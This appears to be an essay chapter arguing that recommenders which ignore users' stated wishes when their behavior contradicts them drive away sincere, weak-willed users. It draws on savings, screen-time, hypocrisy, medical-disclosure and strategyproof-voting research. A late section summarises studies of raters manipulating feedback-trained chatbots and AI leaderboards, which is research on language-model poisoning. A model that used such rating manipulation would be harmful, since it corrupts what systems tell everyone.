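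The experiment shows that a recommender can learn what people wish they wanted, and that people rate the resulting recommendations highly. A skeptic could still doubt that they are better off, unless they kept choosing or paying for such a service after using it for months.

### Change that people asked for and got

People often fail to save for retirement as they plan to. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, the National Bureau of Economic Research reports that 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% followed through. Anyone who treats every gap between words and behavior as lying would conclude that nearly all of the planners lied.

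The Save More Tomorrow pension plan acted on employees' stated wish to save more. Employees pledge only part of their future raises, so their take-home pay never falls. Thaler and Benartzi (2004) report in *Save More Tomorrow (TM)* that at the first company to try the plan, 78% of the employees offered it joined. Four in five of those who joined stayed through four pay raises, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. They had been saving so little that their past behavior would not have suggested they would accept such a plan.

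Later estimates are much smaller, though they concern a different policy. Many employers now raise contributions automatically for everyone who doesn't object. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that this adds only about 0.2% of income to saving in the long run. At 21 companies, 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase and 29% accepted the third. Many people also change jobs and start again at a low contribution rate, and departing employees cash out 42% of the money in their accounts. The 0.2% estimate comes from only two companies, and would be 0.9% if employees accepted the increases at the rate seen in a larger set of American plans.

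Choi and colleagues also found that most of the increases would have happened anyway. Thaler and Benartzi didn't assign employees to the plan at random, so some of their savers may also have saved more without it. The 78% figure isn't typical, since Choi and colleagues cite about 25% for employees who have to sign up for automatic increases themselves.

The difference between the two policies matters for Ana's case, however. The automatic version applies to everybody, including people who never said they wanted to save more, and most of them opt out. The people in Save More Tomorrow had agreed to it, and most of them stayed. Nobody has compared the two in a single experiment, but we would expect this difference if people's stated wishes helped predict whether they would keep accepting help.

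Weaker forms of help change behavior less. Freeman and Skimmyhorn (2025), in *Save more tomorrow, today*, report that the US Defense Department emailed servicemembers who were due a pay raise, encouraging them to save more. Participation rose by about one percentage point among those who weren't yet contributing. That was a large proportional increase because the starting rate was very low, but nearly everyone's behavior stayed the same.

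The phone experiment is the closest parallel to Ana's case. Besides paying some people to cut down, Allcott and colleagues let some set their own daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app became unavailable once its time ran out. The feature was optional, and 89% of those offered it used it. Average use in the group offered the feature fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and was still down after twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which is hard to explain if they had only been saying they wanted to cut down.

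Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to the results and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under ten minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, so a platform that cut everyone's time by a third would make the opposite mistake from the strict rule's, by changing habits that many people want to keep. Asking people whether they want to change is an easy way to start telling these groups apart.

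The study has limitations. Participants had answered Facebook advertisements during the first year of the pandemic, before short videos took over most feeds. The surveys also helped people choose limits that matched their own ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that a settings page alone would have had less effect.

### Feeds that take instructions

A phone limit works from outside the feed, but Ana's request would have to work inside it, and researchers have begun to build systems that allow this. An ordinary recommender scores an item by adding up its predictions of clicks, likes and so on, each multiplied by a weight. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), Carroll, Foote and colleagues add another weighted term, a prediction of how well the item fits what the user has typed. The formula doesn't exclude requests that clash with the user's history.

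Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the version with typed requests for eight minutes each, and also a version with only genre and decade filters. They rated their satisfaction at 5.7 out of 7 with typed requests and 4.9 without. Carroll and colleagues had put nearly all the weight on the request, yet people marked similar shares of films as interesting in both versions, 16% and 14%. The users were film enthusiasts looking for something to watch, so probably few were trying to change a habit.

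People also need help saying what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build one. An AI system then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose and about awkward cases, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light humor. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, and 29% preferred the one built from their first description. Others got similar written guidance without an interviewer and split almost evenly between their first and second attempts. Some gaps between words and behavior may therefore close when a system asks a better question, but a system that has already treated the first answer as a lie is unlikely to ask one.

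Following what people say doesn't always make them watch less. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on a short-video platform, in which a recommender trained partly on users' questionnaire answers raised both their satisfaction and their watch time. This is good news for a company that worries about losing watch time if it follows what users say. It is less good for Ana, because a platform can follow her opinion of each video and still ignore her opinion of the whole evening. She might honestly rate every video highly and still wish she had stopped after an hour.

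The instructions that platforms accept have the same gap. Instagram and Facebook take typed requests about topics, as described earlier. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* lists a Threads experiment called Dear Algo, in which users post requests such as "less celebrity gossip", and a YouTube experiment with a typed prompt for a custom feed. TikTok has sliders for topics, and Bluesky lets people switch to a different ranking system. All of these change what people see, but none lets people ask to spend less time on the platform.

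Having a control doesn't guarantee that it works, either. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked more than 100 times to see less of the distressing medical content and kept getting it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, documented the case in 2023. One case can't show how often this happens or why the requests failed. But a recommender that followed the strict rule would treat an anxious person who can't help clicking on symptoms the same way, since every click would count against the next request.

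Some proposed laws would forbid that. A model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research center, would require platforms to take all reasonable steps to make their feeds consistent with the preferences users express. A platform that discarded a request because the user's behavior contradicted it would have trouble arguing that it had complied.

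## How the rule teaches people to hide weak will

After a few tries, Ana has a fair idea of which requests her recommender acts on, even without reading its formula. Asking for one hour changes nothing, while asking for two and a half makes the evening slightly shorter. If she sincerely wants one hour but is weak-willed and gives in most nights, stating her aim honestly gets her nothing.

### What Ana can still do

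She has roughly four options. The estimates below use the same tolerance of half an hour and weight on words of 0.4 as before.

| What Ana does | Hours in the log | Her request | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States her real aim | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Understates it | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Says nothing | 3.0 | None | 3.0 |
| Watches half her hours logged out, then states her aim | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

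Stating her aim gets her the same result as saying nothing, so if typing the request takes any effort or embarrasses her, she may as well stay silent. Asking for 2.5 hours, at the edge of the tolerance, gets her as much as words alone can. But she doesn't want 2.5 hours, so the rule gives an honest user a reason to misreport, which it was meant to prevent.

She doesn't gain much by it, either. In the monthly calculation behind the habit loop, her viewing moves half the way toward the recommender's target and temptation adds 0.1 hours. With a target of 2.8, next month she watches

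3 + 0.5(2.8 − 3) + 0.1 = 3 hours.

If she keeps asking for half an hour less than she watches, the two pulls cancel and she stays at three hours. That is better than the four hours she would reach after ten months of honest requests, but a learner that gave her words the same weight without a cut-off would bring her down to 1.5 hours. Understating lets her cut down only if the weight times the tolerance is more than 0.2 hours, and here it is exactly 0.2. With a weight of 0.6, her viewing would fall by three minutes a month, and she would need two and a half years to get to 1.5 hours.

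Even this requires her to know what the log contains. If she thinks she watches two and a half hours and so asks for two, the recommender discards the request. Since most people misjudge their screen time, many would fail even when trying to satisfy the rule.

Understated requests also mislead the designer. A designer who reads thousands of requests for half an hour less may reasonably conclude that hardly anyone wants a big change and that the tolerance was set about right.

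Hiding the behavior moves the estimate furthest but helps least with the problem. The recommender now aims at 1.3 hours on an account where Ana watches 1.5, and it can do nothing about the other hour and a half that she hides. She has to appear self-controlled before the recommender will help her with her weak will. People already keep things off their record for other reasons. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which some music listeners said they use private browsing so that a passing curiosity won't affect their recommendations.

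Ana could also stop telling the algorithm what she wants and try to steer it with her choices. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what that would take. A user's reflective side decides whether to open an item, her impulsive side decides how long she stays, and the algorithm maximizes viewing time. Suppose a tempting series holds Ana for 60 minutes each time she opens it, while the films she would rather see hold her for 20. The algorithm will favor the films only if she opens the series less than one time in three when it is offered, because otherwise the series brings in at least as much viewing per offer.

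Each time Ana refuses an offer, she gives up some enjoyment now to get better offers later. Shirali proves that this effort benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The others end up serving the algorithm's goal instead of their own. That is a lot to ask of someone who can't refuse. The model also assumes that her reflective side fully controls what she opens, which may not be true of Ana at ten at night.

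Shirali also finds that users don't have to look nearly as far ahead if they can signal disinterest with a little extra effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for them. This works only if the algorithm counts the click. If it discarded the click whenever the viewing record contradicted it, users would have to look as far ahead as before.

### A penalty that stops liars but spares the weak-willed

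A designer who worries about liars might go further and punish people for a gap between their words and behavior, for instance by ignoring their next ten requests. In the signaling game of Jeffers and Schaefer, a big enough penalty makes people's professed values reliable, partly because honest speakers are almost never punished. Weak-willed speakers do risk punishment, so the game needs another parameter to account for them. The extension below is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its quantities for a real recommender.

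- Being believed is worth 1 to anyone who speaks, and silence is worth 0.
- A liar's behavior shows a gap with probability d.
- A sincere but weak-willed speaker's behavior shows a gap with probability r.
- Anyone whose behavior shows a gap pays a penalty of c.

If the penalty is c, a liar who speaks can expect a payoff of 1 − dc, where d is her chance of being penalized, so she stays silent once c is greater than 1/d. A sincere but weak-willed speaker, whose chance of being penalized is r, can expect 1 − rc and stays silent once c is greater than 1/r. The penalty silences the liar but not the sincere speaker only if it lies between 1/d and 1/r, which requires r to be smaller than d.

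| d (liar) | r (weak-willed) | Liar falls silent above | Weak-willed speaker falls silent above | Penalties that silence only the liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 3.33 | 1.11 to 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.11 | None |

If the weak-willed speaker gives in to temptation only three times in ten, a penalty of 2 does what the designer wants. The liar can expect to lose 0.8 by speaking, while the weak-willed speaker can still expect to gain. But the penalty for her lapses sharply reduces that gain, from 1 to 0.4.

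If an honest but weak-willed speaker lapses as often as a liar gets caught, any penalty large enough to stop one from speaking also stops the other. The result is worse if the liar is careful and acts as he said he would half the time. A penalty of 1.5 then leaves the liar 0.25 better off for speaking and the weak-willed speaker 0.35 worse off, so only the honest speaker stops talking.

Ana's log already shows three hours when she asks for one, so her r is close to 1. Anyone asking for help with a habit is in much the same position, because a person who had already got down to an hour wouldn't need to ask. A low r fits promises that people are seldom tempted to break. The habit loop can also raise r over time, so a penalty that didn't keep someone from speaking up in January may do so by June.

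The strict rule alone sets c to 1, which is too low in this game to scare anyone into silence. But with d and r both at 0.9, speaking is worth only 0.1 to either person. If the effort or embarrassment of stating a wish outweighs that, both give up. A weak-willed speaker under the strict rule therefore stops asking because it is almost never worth the trouble, not because she fears the consequences.

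The illustration assumes that being believed is worth the same to everyone. Changing that assumption can reopen the window or shut it further. If being believed is worth 3 to a sincere speaker, because she badly wants help, she keeps talking until c passes 3.33, even with r at 0.9. This is plausible for a personal learner, but there a liar mostly gets herself an evening she doesn't want, so there was little need to deter her. With a pooled learner, the liar may instead be the one who gains 3, since she can change what everybody gets. A designer would then have to set c above 3.33 to stop her, and the weak-willed would stop speaking at a much lower c.

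### Admitting the lapse

Ana could also say, "I want one hour, and I know I watch three." Among people, adding the second half seems to change how listeners take the first. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* reports five studies by Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) on why hypocrites annoy us. Jordan and colleagues suspected that condemning an act implies that you don't do it, and that people resent the false impression rather than the hypocrite's inconsistency, lack of self-control or knowing wrongdoing.

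The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* opens with a study in which 619 people read four short stories, about doping on a track team, cheating on a chemistry exam, missing a deadline and infidelity in a hiking club. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only when the story didn't reveal how the character behaved, so they were treating condemnation as evidence of behavior. A second study found that condemning the misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do that."

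The fourth study is the one that bears on Ana. It compared three kinds of people who all did the same wrong thing:

- traditional hypocrites, who condemned it;
- "honest hypocrites", who condemned it but admitted that they sometimes did it;
- people who did it and kept quiet about the morals of it.

Participants disliked the traditional hypocrites more than the honest ones. They judged the honest ones, who admitted that their words and actions conflicted, no worse than the people who kept quiet. In the last study, the hypocrite confessed to a different but equally serious misdeed, and this didn't help. General humility is therefore not enough, because the admission has to correct the particular false impression.

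Jeffers and Schaefer accept this result and think it supports their account. They argue that an honest hypocrite has cancelled her signal, so she poses no threat to the system of moral talk and nobody needs to punish her. Their game doesn't include such a person, but their reasoning would exempt Ana from punishment. A designer who uses their argument for deterrence should also include this exemption.

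Ana's admission of how much she watches changes neither her stated value nor her record, so a recommender following the strict rule throws it out along with her request. Yet the admission could help a learner that weighs possible explanations. In the earlier example, Ana's request for one hour raised the probability that she meant it from 50% to 75%. Suppose half of the sincere people who make this request also admit how much they watch, but only a fifth of the insincere ones do. If Ana admits it, the odds that she is sincere rise from 3 to 1 to 7.5 to 1, or about 88%.

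Those shares are invented, and liars could learn to add the admission. They would lose very little by doing so, since the recommender already has the log. A friend who confesses to something you hadn't noticed gives up more than Ana does by confessing to hours the system has already counted. The studies also concerned moral condemnation in stories about strangers, whereas Ana isn't condemning anyone. The result is a good reason not to assume bad faith when someone admits to a gap between their words and behavior, but it doesn't show that the admission proves good faith.

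Human listeners also sometimes penalize candor. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies, with 3,545 participants in all, comparing speakers who said it is never okay to lie with speakers who said it sometimes is. Both kinds of speaker then lied. Listeners often penalized the flexible speakers more, although those speakers had described themselves accurately. They took the absolute stance as a better sign of future honesty, even from someone who had just broken it. Speakers, including US government officials, expected this. So even without a recommender, people already have a reason to profess stricter standards than they keep.

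The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because honest hypocrites keep the standard and admit that they fall short, while Huppert's flexible speakers lower the standard. People would tend to forgive Ana for saying "one hour, but I keep failing" and be less impressed by "two and a half is fine." The strict rule instead accepts the lowered aim and ignores the real one.

People may also become less forgiving when someone keeps lapsing. In *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, the psychologist Hyeman Choi (2022) had participants judge someone who did something immoral, publicly expressed guilt or shame, and then did it again. Participants judged the person more hypocritical after guilt than after shame, apparently because they took guilt as a sign that the person would change. If Ana's admission sounds like a promise to do better, each further lapse may count against her. It would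 be safer for her to simply describe what usually happens at ten o'clock, and more useful to the recommender.

### What people keep from their doctors

Many people don't admit a lapse when they expect the listener to judge them. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 4,510 American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. One sample came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and averaged 36 years old, and the other came from a survey panel of people aged 50 and over.

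| Ever avoided telling a clinician that they | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 25% | 20% |
| Didn't take medicine as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| Didn't exercise | 22% | 22% |
| Any of the seven things | 81% | 61% |

Weak will is most likely to show in diet, exercise and missed pills, and roughly a fifth to a quarter of people had hidden each of these from a clinician. Their most common reason was that they didn't want the clinician to judge or lecture them. The survey offered this reason only for questions about behavior, and when it did, people chose it 82% of the time in the younger sample and 64% in the older one. The next most common reasons were not wanting to hear how bad the habit was for them, then embarrassment. About a third of the time, people said they didn't want to have to make a difficult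 change the clinician would recommend. Some of them probably had no wish to change, and so weren't struggling against the habit they hid.

In both samples, people in worse health were more likely to have withheld information. If the same were true of recommender systems, the users with the strongest habits would be the least candid about them, and these users have the most to gain from help.

These figures count anyone who had ever withheld something, even at a single appointment ten years ago. In a commentary quoted in AJMC's *Most Patients Have Held Back the Truth From Doctors, JAMA Results Show*, the psychologist Arthur Elstein suggests that this wording may overstate the problem. Levy and colleagues think their figures are more likely to be too low, since people who hide things from doctors may also hide them in surveys. People may also have made up their reasons for withholding afterwards.

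#### Counselors who confront

Addiction counselors once commonly confronted clients with the gap between their words and their drinking. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) compared this with a gentler approach. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups. Two groups got a two-session checkup immediately, one with a confrontational counselor and the other with a counselor who started from the client's own view. The third group had to wait for the checkup.

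Confronted clients resisted significantly more, and clients who resisted more were doing worse a year later. But the two counseling styles didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking, which fell by 57% within six weeks across the study. How much a counselor confronted a client had a correlation of 0.65 with how much that client was drinking a year later. The study had few clients, and counselors may have confronted hardest those who were already doing badly, so this correlation doesn't prove that confrontation makes people drink.

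The wider evidence is clearer. In *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, White and Miller (2007) report that four decades of research had not produced one clinical trial in which confrontational counseling worked, while several trials had documented harm, especially to vulnerable people. Miller worked on both papers and had taken a side in this debate, but one successful trial would have refuted the claim.

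None of this research measured admissions directly. Resistance means arguing, denying or changing the subject, and a client can resist while being frank about how much he drinks.

#### Whether people feel judged by a machine

The comparison with doctors is considerably weaker because a recommender can't look disappointed. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who chose to share an emotional experience with an AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a human, by nearly two points on the rating scale. But people who chose a human thought humans were just as nonjudgmental. Users of the health coaching system in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) told it about anxiety, overwork and a death in the family. They shared more than they would comfortably tell other people, mainly because they didn't feel judged.

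That candor may depend on how the system behaves. *Structured Exploration* attributes it partly to the absence of social consequences. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a review of work on conversational systems, reports mixed results. People may feel less judged by such a system than by a person, but more judged when it looks human or recalls exactly what they said before. A recommender that checks every request against months of viewing may make people feel judged in the same way.

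The clinic evidence probably applies best to a system that tells Ana it doesn't believe her. A message such as "Your activity suggests you prefer longer sessions" would be a small confrontation. If the recommender silently drops her request, she has no reason to feel judged, and if she stops asking, it will be because asking doesn't work. She also has less to gain than a patient by denying the habit, because the recommender can see what she watches on it, while doctors can't see what their patients eat. She would be more likely to stop mentioning her aim or to watch somewhere else.

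Nobody seems to have tested this directly by telling some users that a learner ignores statements their behavior contradicts, then counting how many still admit to a lapse. The closest study is an experiment by Cen and colleagues, in which 750 people adjusted how they used a music player according to what they thought its algorithm tracked. The experiment didn't measure admissions, but it shows that people adapt their behavior to a learner's rule, so they would probably adapt their words too.

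### The reply that only insincere talk would disappear

A defender of the strict rule might welcome the silence, arguing that people who mean what they say have nothing to fear from a comparison with their behavior, so whoever stops talking has shown that she didn't mean it.

This is wrong because sincere people have gaps too. The recommender responds to the size of the gap, and a sincere Ana who watches three hours has the same gap as a liar who does, so both get the same answer and have the same reason to stop asking. If under a quarter of such gaps are lies, as seems likely for wishes about habits, then at least three sincere people stop asking for every liar who does.

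The people who keep stating their preferences are also not especially honest. Some are content with what they watch and say so. The rest have learned that the recommender accepts requests within half an hour of their logged viewing. A liar loses nothing by switching to such a request because she didn't care whether her old one was true, but a sincere person has to start lying to do the same. Some sincere people will refuse, and the recommender will then get fewer requests from them than from the liars the designer was trying to stop.

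Some of the lost wishes were surely too weak to matter. People often say they ought to watch less television without much wanting to, and a recommender doesn't need that information. A more careful defender of the rule could say the same of all the lost wishes, because anyone serious would delete the app or pay for a lock. But the Philippine smokers were about five times as likely to sign a contract to quit when someone came by each week to collect the money. If a weekly visit makes that much difference to whether people act on a wish, a person who gives up after the recommender ignores her five times may have wanted the shorter evening as much as someone who kept asking.

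## Which manipulation the rule blocks and which it misses

Driving away sincere people like Ana might be worth it if the strict rule stopped enough liars from getting their way. How much the rule protects anyone depends on what a liar could gain and whether she is the system's only user or shares it with others.

### Lying to a recommender of one's own

Lying to a personal learner mostly makes the liar's own service worse, so Ana would need some other reason to ask for one hour when she doesn't want it. The most likely reason is that other people may see the record, such as friends who can view her list of interests or a partner who shares the account.

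The strict rule benefits this liar. Her settings page still shows one hour to anyone who looks, while the recommender keeps serving her three. If the recommender had followed her setting, she would have been served less television. Under the strict rule she loses nothing by lying, so the rule probably encourages lying for show.

Sincere people also have a reason to misreport when a learner discounts their words. With a weight of 0.4 and no cut-off, Ana's viewing in the monthly calculation settled half an hour above whatever she asked for. If she works this out, she can ask for half an hour and get the one hour she wants. The strict rule would block this misreport even though it harms nobody.

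### Lying to a system that other people share

Five housemates share a speaker that learns how loud to play music, from 0 to 10. Ben likes 6 and the others like 2, 3, 4 and 5. The speaker plays at the average of the volumes they report, so honest reports give 4. If Ben says 10, the volume rises to 4.8, which is 0.8 closer to what he and the housemate who likes 5 want, and 0.8 further from what the other three want. In general, one person's exaggeration shifts the average by the size of the exaggeration divided by the number of people.

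The strict rule deals with this well. When Ben is home alone, he sets the speaker to 6. If the tolerance is 1, his claim of 10 is too far from his behavior, so the learner counts him as a 6 and the volume returns to 4. The rule would still accept a claim of 7. At a weight of 0.4, the learner would then count him as 6.4, and the volume would rise to 4.08. Even if all five housemates exaggerated in the same direction by the full tolerance, they would move the volume by only 0.4. Lies within the tolerance get past the rule, but they have little effect unless the tolerance is large.

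There is an easier way to stop Ben, which is to use the median (the middle report) instead of the average.

| What Ben says | Average of reports | Average under the strict rule | Median of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the truth) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.08 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

Ben can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would make the music quieter. If each housemate only wants the volume as close as possible to their own favorite level, nobody can gain by lying. The learner also doesn't need to know what anyone plays when alone. If a housemate plays music at 6 out of habit but sincerely prefers 3 to protect his hearing, the median uses 3 for him, while the strict rule uses 6.

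### Raters who want to steer a chatbot

Chatbot training is a much more complicated version of the shared speaker case, because raters disagree about many features at once. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who may misreport their preferences to pull the finished system their way. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. They prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof.

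They also prove that a single strategic rater can make one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about. Suppose a rater is outvoted on every matter of substance, but the answers he likes happen to contain tables, which no rater cares about either way. If he claims to strongly prefer tables, the learner chooses answers that have them, and he gets the substance he wanted. This is a worst case built for a proof, so it shows how bad the results can get but not how often they get that bad.

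Ruling out any gain from lying can greatly reduce a system's benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, an exactly strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver at most 1/k of the average benefit that the best system would, no matter how many ratings it collects. With a hundred raters, that is 1%. Their argument relies on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem about voting, which in effect means the method must either always obey one particular rater or always choose between the same two outcomes.

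Their remedy settles for making lies nearly useless:

1. From each rater's choices, the learner estimates how much that rater values each feature of an answer, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median across raters. Because the individual estimates are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. It picks the system that does best if the true medians turn out to be the least favorable ones in that range.

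The guarantee needs an extra assumption, roughly that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Under that assumption, the upper limit on what a rater can still gain by lying halves when each rater provides four times as many comparisons.

The remedy also costs some quality. If each of k raters makes n comparisons and answers have d features, the loss is at most on the order of

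√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The first term comes from using the median in place of the average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from estimating each rater's tastes from limited data, and it grows with the number of raters. Going from 25 raters to 100 halves the first term, but each rater then has to make about sixteen times as many comparisons just to keep the second from growing.

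The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose four raters mildly like jokes, at +1 each, and a fifth loathes them, at −9. A learner that uses the average, −1, would leave jokes out, while one that uses the median, +1, would keep them. Keeping them is right if the fifth rater is exaggerating, but unfair to her if she isn't. More raters would reduce the loss only if the median and the average came closer together, which wouldn't happen in a population split like this one.

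The remedy never compares what raters say with what they do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives two other ways to make a method strategyproof, also without looking at behavior. The first puts each question the system will face to a vote that counts only which option a person prefers, so she gains nothing by exaggerating how much she prefers it. The second draws one person at random and follows her preferences. Her report matters only if she is drawn, and in that case she wants it to be accurate.

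The evidence that this threat is real comes from experiments. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in tests on small open models that one ordinary user's ratings could change what a model trained on feedback tells everyone. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that people can also manipulate public rankings that pool votes on AI models. Raters may also have financial motives. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites research on paid workers who misreport their preferences to gain influence or earn more.

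The strict rule would do little to prevent any of this manipulation. When someone gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, that rating is usually the only evidence the system has, so there is no separate behavior for the rating to contradict.

### When survey answers have consequences

Economists have long studied this problem because governments use surveys to decide what to build and companies use them to decide what to sell. In *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, Carson and Groves (2010) call a question consequential if the person answering thinks her answer might influence a decision and cares how that decision turns out. If either condition fails, every answer serves her equally well, so economic theory doesn't predict what she will say. If both hold, she should give whichever answer is likely to get her the best result, which is sometimes the truth.

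An early version of their argument, written with Mark Machina, appears in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). In one example, the owner of a bar with a single draft beer asks the regulars whether to replace the $1 domestic beer with a $2 import. Unlike some questions, this one gives them no reason to lie, because they will get one beer or the other whatever they answer.

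| Question | Answer that serves the respondent best |
|---|---|
| Should the town build this park, if everyone has to pay a $50 tax for it? | The truth |
| Would you give $50 to a fund for the park? | Yes, if she wants the park, since she can decide later not to pay |
| Would you buy this new product for $50? | Yes, if she might ever want it |
| Would you keep buying a product you already use if the price rose? | Sounding readier to stop than she is, to keep the price down |
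| Which one of these three parks should the town build? | Sometimes her second choice, if her favorite looks sure to lose |

The empirical results mostly fit the theory. Carson and Groves cite a water supply question in Rhode Island, where 48% of survey respondents were in favor at a cost of $250, and 46% of voters were in favor in a later binding vote at that price. People do overstate how much they will donate and which new products they will buy. Carson and Groves attribute most claims of hypothetical bias to these two kinds of questions, or to experiments where the answers had no consequences. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) also reports that a field experiment on voting for a public good had results consistent with the theory.

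The strict rule applies regardless of how much a person had to gain. The designer of a shared system could often do better by changing the question, as the bar owner does, so that the truth is the best answer for the person giving it.

### Matters on which nobody's behavior shows

People often run surveys because there is no behavior to observe. In the opening remarks of the Environmental Law Institute's volume, a US Environmental Protection Agency official says that asking people is the only method available for many environmental goods. If someone exaggerates what a clean lake is worth to her, there is no record of lake purchases to check her answer against. No log shows how Ana thinks a chatbot should answer a stranger's medical question, either. The strict rule can't be applied in these cases because there is no behavioral estimate b to compare with what people say. A designer who trusts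 every unchecked statement will accept all the lies, but would learn nothing by rejecting them all.

Another approach is to make lying risky even though nobody can check the answer. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried this in Warsaw. They asked people the most they would pay in extra tax each year for solar panels in public places such as stations and parks. In an ordinary survey, a supporter has reason to overstate this amount if the total decides whether the city builds the panels, and to understate it if her answer sets her own bill.

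With choice-matching, people also say what they would pay for something that is actually for sale. The researchers warn them that the purchase may use the price given by someone with a similar answer about the panels instead of their own. If taste for the panels is related to taste for the item on sale, a truthful answer matches a person with people whose tastes are like hers. If she lies, she risks buying, or failing to buy, at the price of someone whose tastes differ from hers.

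People who answered under choice-matching named significantly higher amounts than people in an ordinary survey. We would expect lower amounts if people normally exaggerate and the method makes them honest. But this doesn't prove that the higher amounts are accurate, because the method works only if people's tastes for the two goods are related and people understand the incentive.

### Behavior staged to match the lie

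Ben can instead turn the speaker up to 10 whenever he is home alone, then leave the room. After a few weeks his record shows 10, so his claim of 10 matches it and the strict rule accepts it. The shared volume goes to 4.8, the same level his lie would have produced if the learner had averaged the reports. He doesn't need to make the claim, because the learner already counts him as a 10. Since the rule gives words almost no influence, anyone who wants to manipulate the system has more reason to stage their behavior.

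People do shape their records, as the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues showed. The analysis covered 657 people, who each had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second session, some were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some were told the same about listening time, and some got no information. The songs were random throughout, so any difference in behavior came from what people believed.

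Participants who had heard that likes mattered used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as those who had heard that listening time mattered, according to the headline figure, though the averages of 11.7 and 6.4 give a ratio closer to 1.8. Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They clicked like or dislike 3.6 more times than the rest, skipped more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have been training the algorithm at the expense of enjoying the music.

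Average listening time did not differ significantly with what people had heard about the algorithm. Someone who lingers on her favorites and rushes through the rest can leave her average unchanged, so this result does not establish that people are less willing to fake listening than to click a button. Listening times varied more among people who had heard that the algorithm counted listening time, though the difference could be due to chance.

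Around 47% of participants described deliberately steering the algorithm on platforms they use. That figure is unreliable, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the written answers ten times and the results varied widely between runs. The answers are more informative. One person leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get different recommendations. Another likes and dislikes things at random on YouTube, and will "even walk out of the room" while something plays.

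Much of this behavior wasn't meant to mislead anyone. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song she hated because she loves punk and wanted more of it. Her click misstated her opinion of the song but accurately reflected her taste for punk. A learner that treats clicks as plain facts would conclude that she liked the song, while one that asked her what she meant by the click might not. The participants were told what the algorithm tracked, while users of real platforms have to guess, so the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory.

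#### Whether faking behavior costs too much

A defender of the strict rule can reply that faking behavior takes more effort than faking words, so the rule still stops most liars. This is often true, and the speaker shows when. Let v be what one extra step of volume is worth to Ben, and c what it costs him to fake one extra step in his own record. If n people share the speaker, each step he fakes raises the volume by 1/n, so faking pays only if

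v/n > c.

For words, c is close to zero, so even a tiny gain is enough to make faking worthwhile. For behavior, c can be large. If a thousand people share the system, Ben would have to value a step of volume more than a thousand times as much as he minds faking one, so few ordinary users would bother. The reply is strongest where behavior takes money, attention or physical presence, as with a gym that scans cards at the door.

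The rule is much weaker where the learner records behavior that takes little effort to stage, such as a click or a playlist left running in an empty room. It also fails against people with a lot at stake, such as a company promoting its own product, and against anyone who controls many accounts, since each extra account adds to the shift. These are the people a designer should worry about most, and they have the means to stage behavior.

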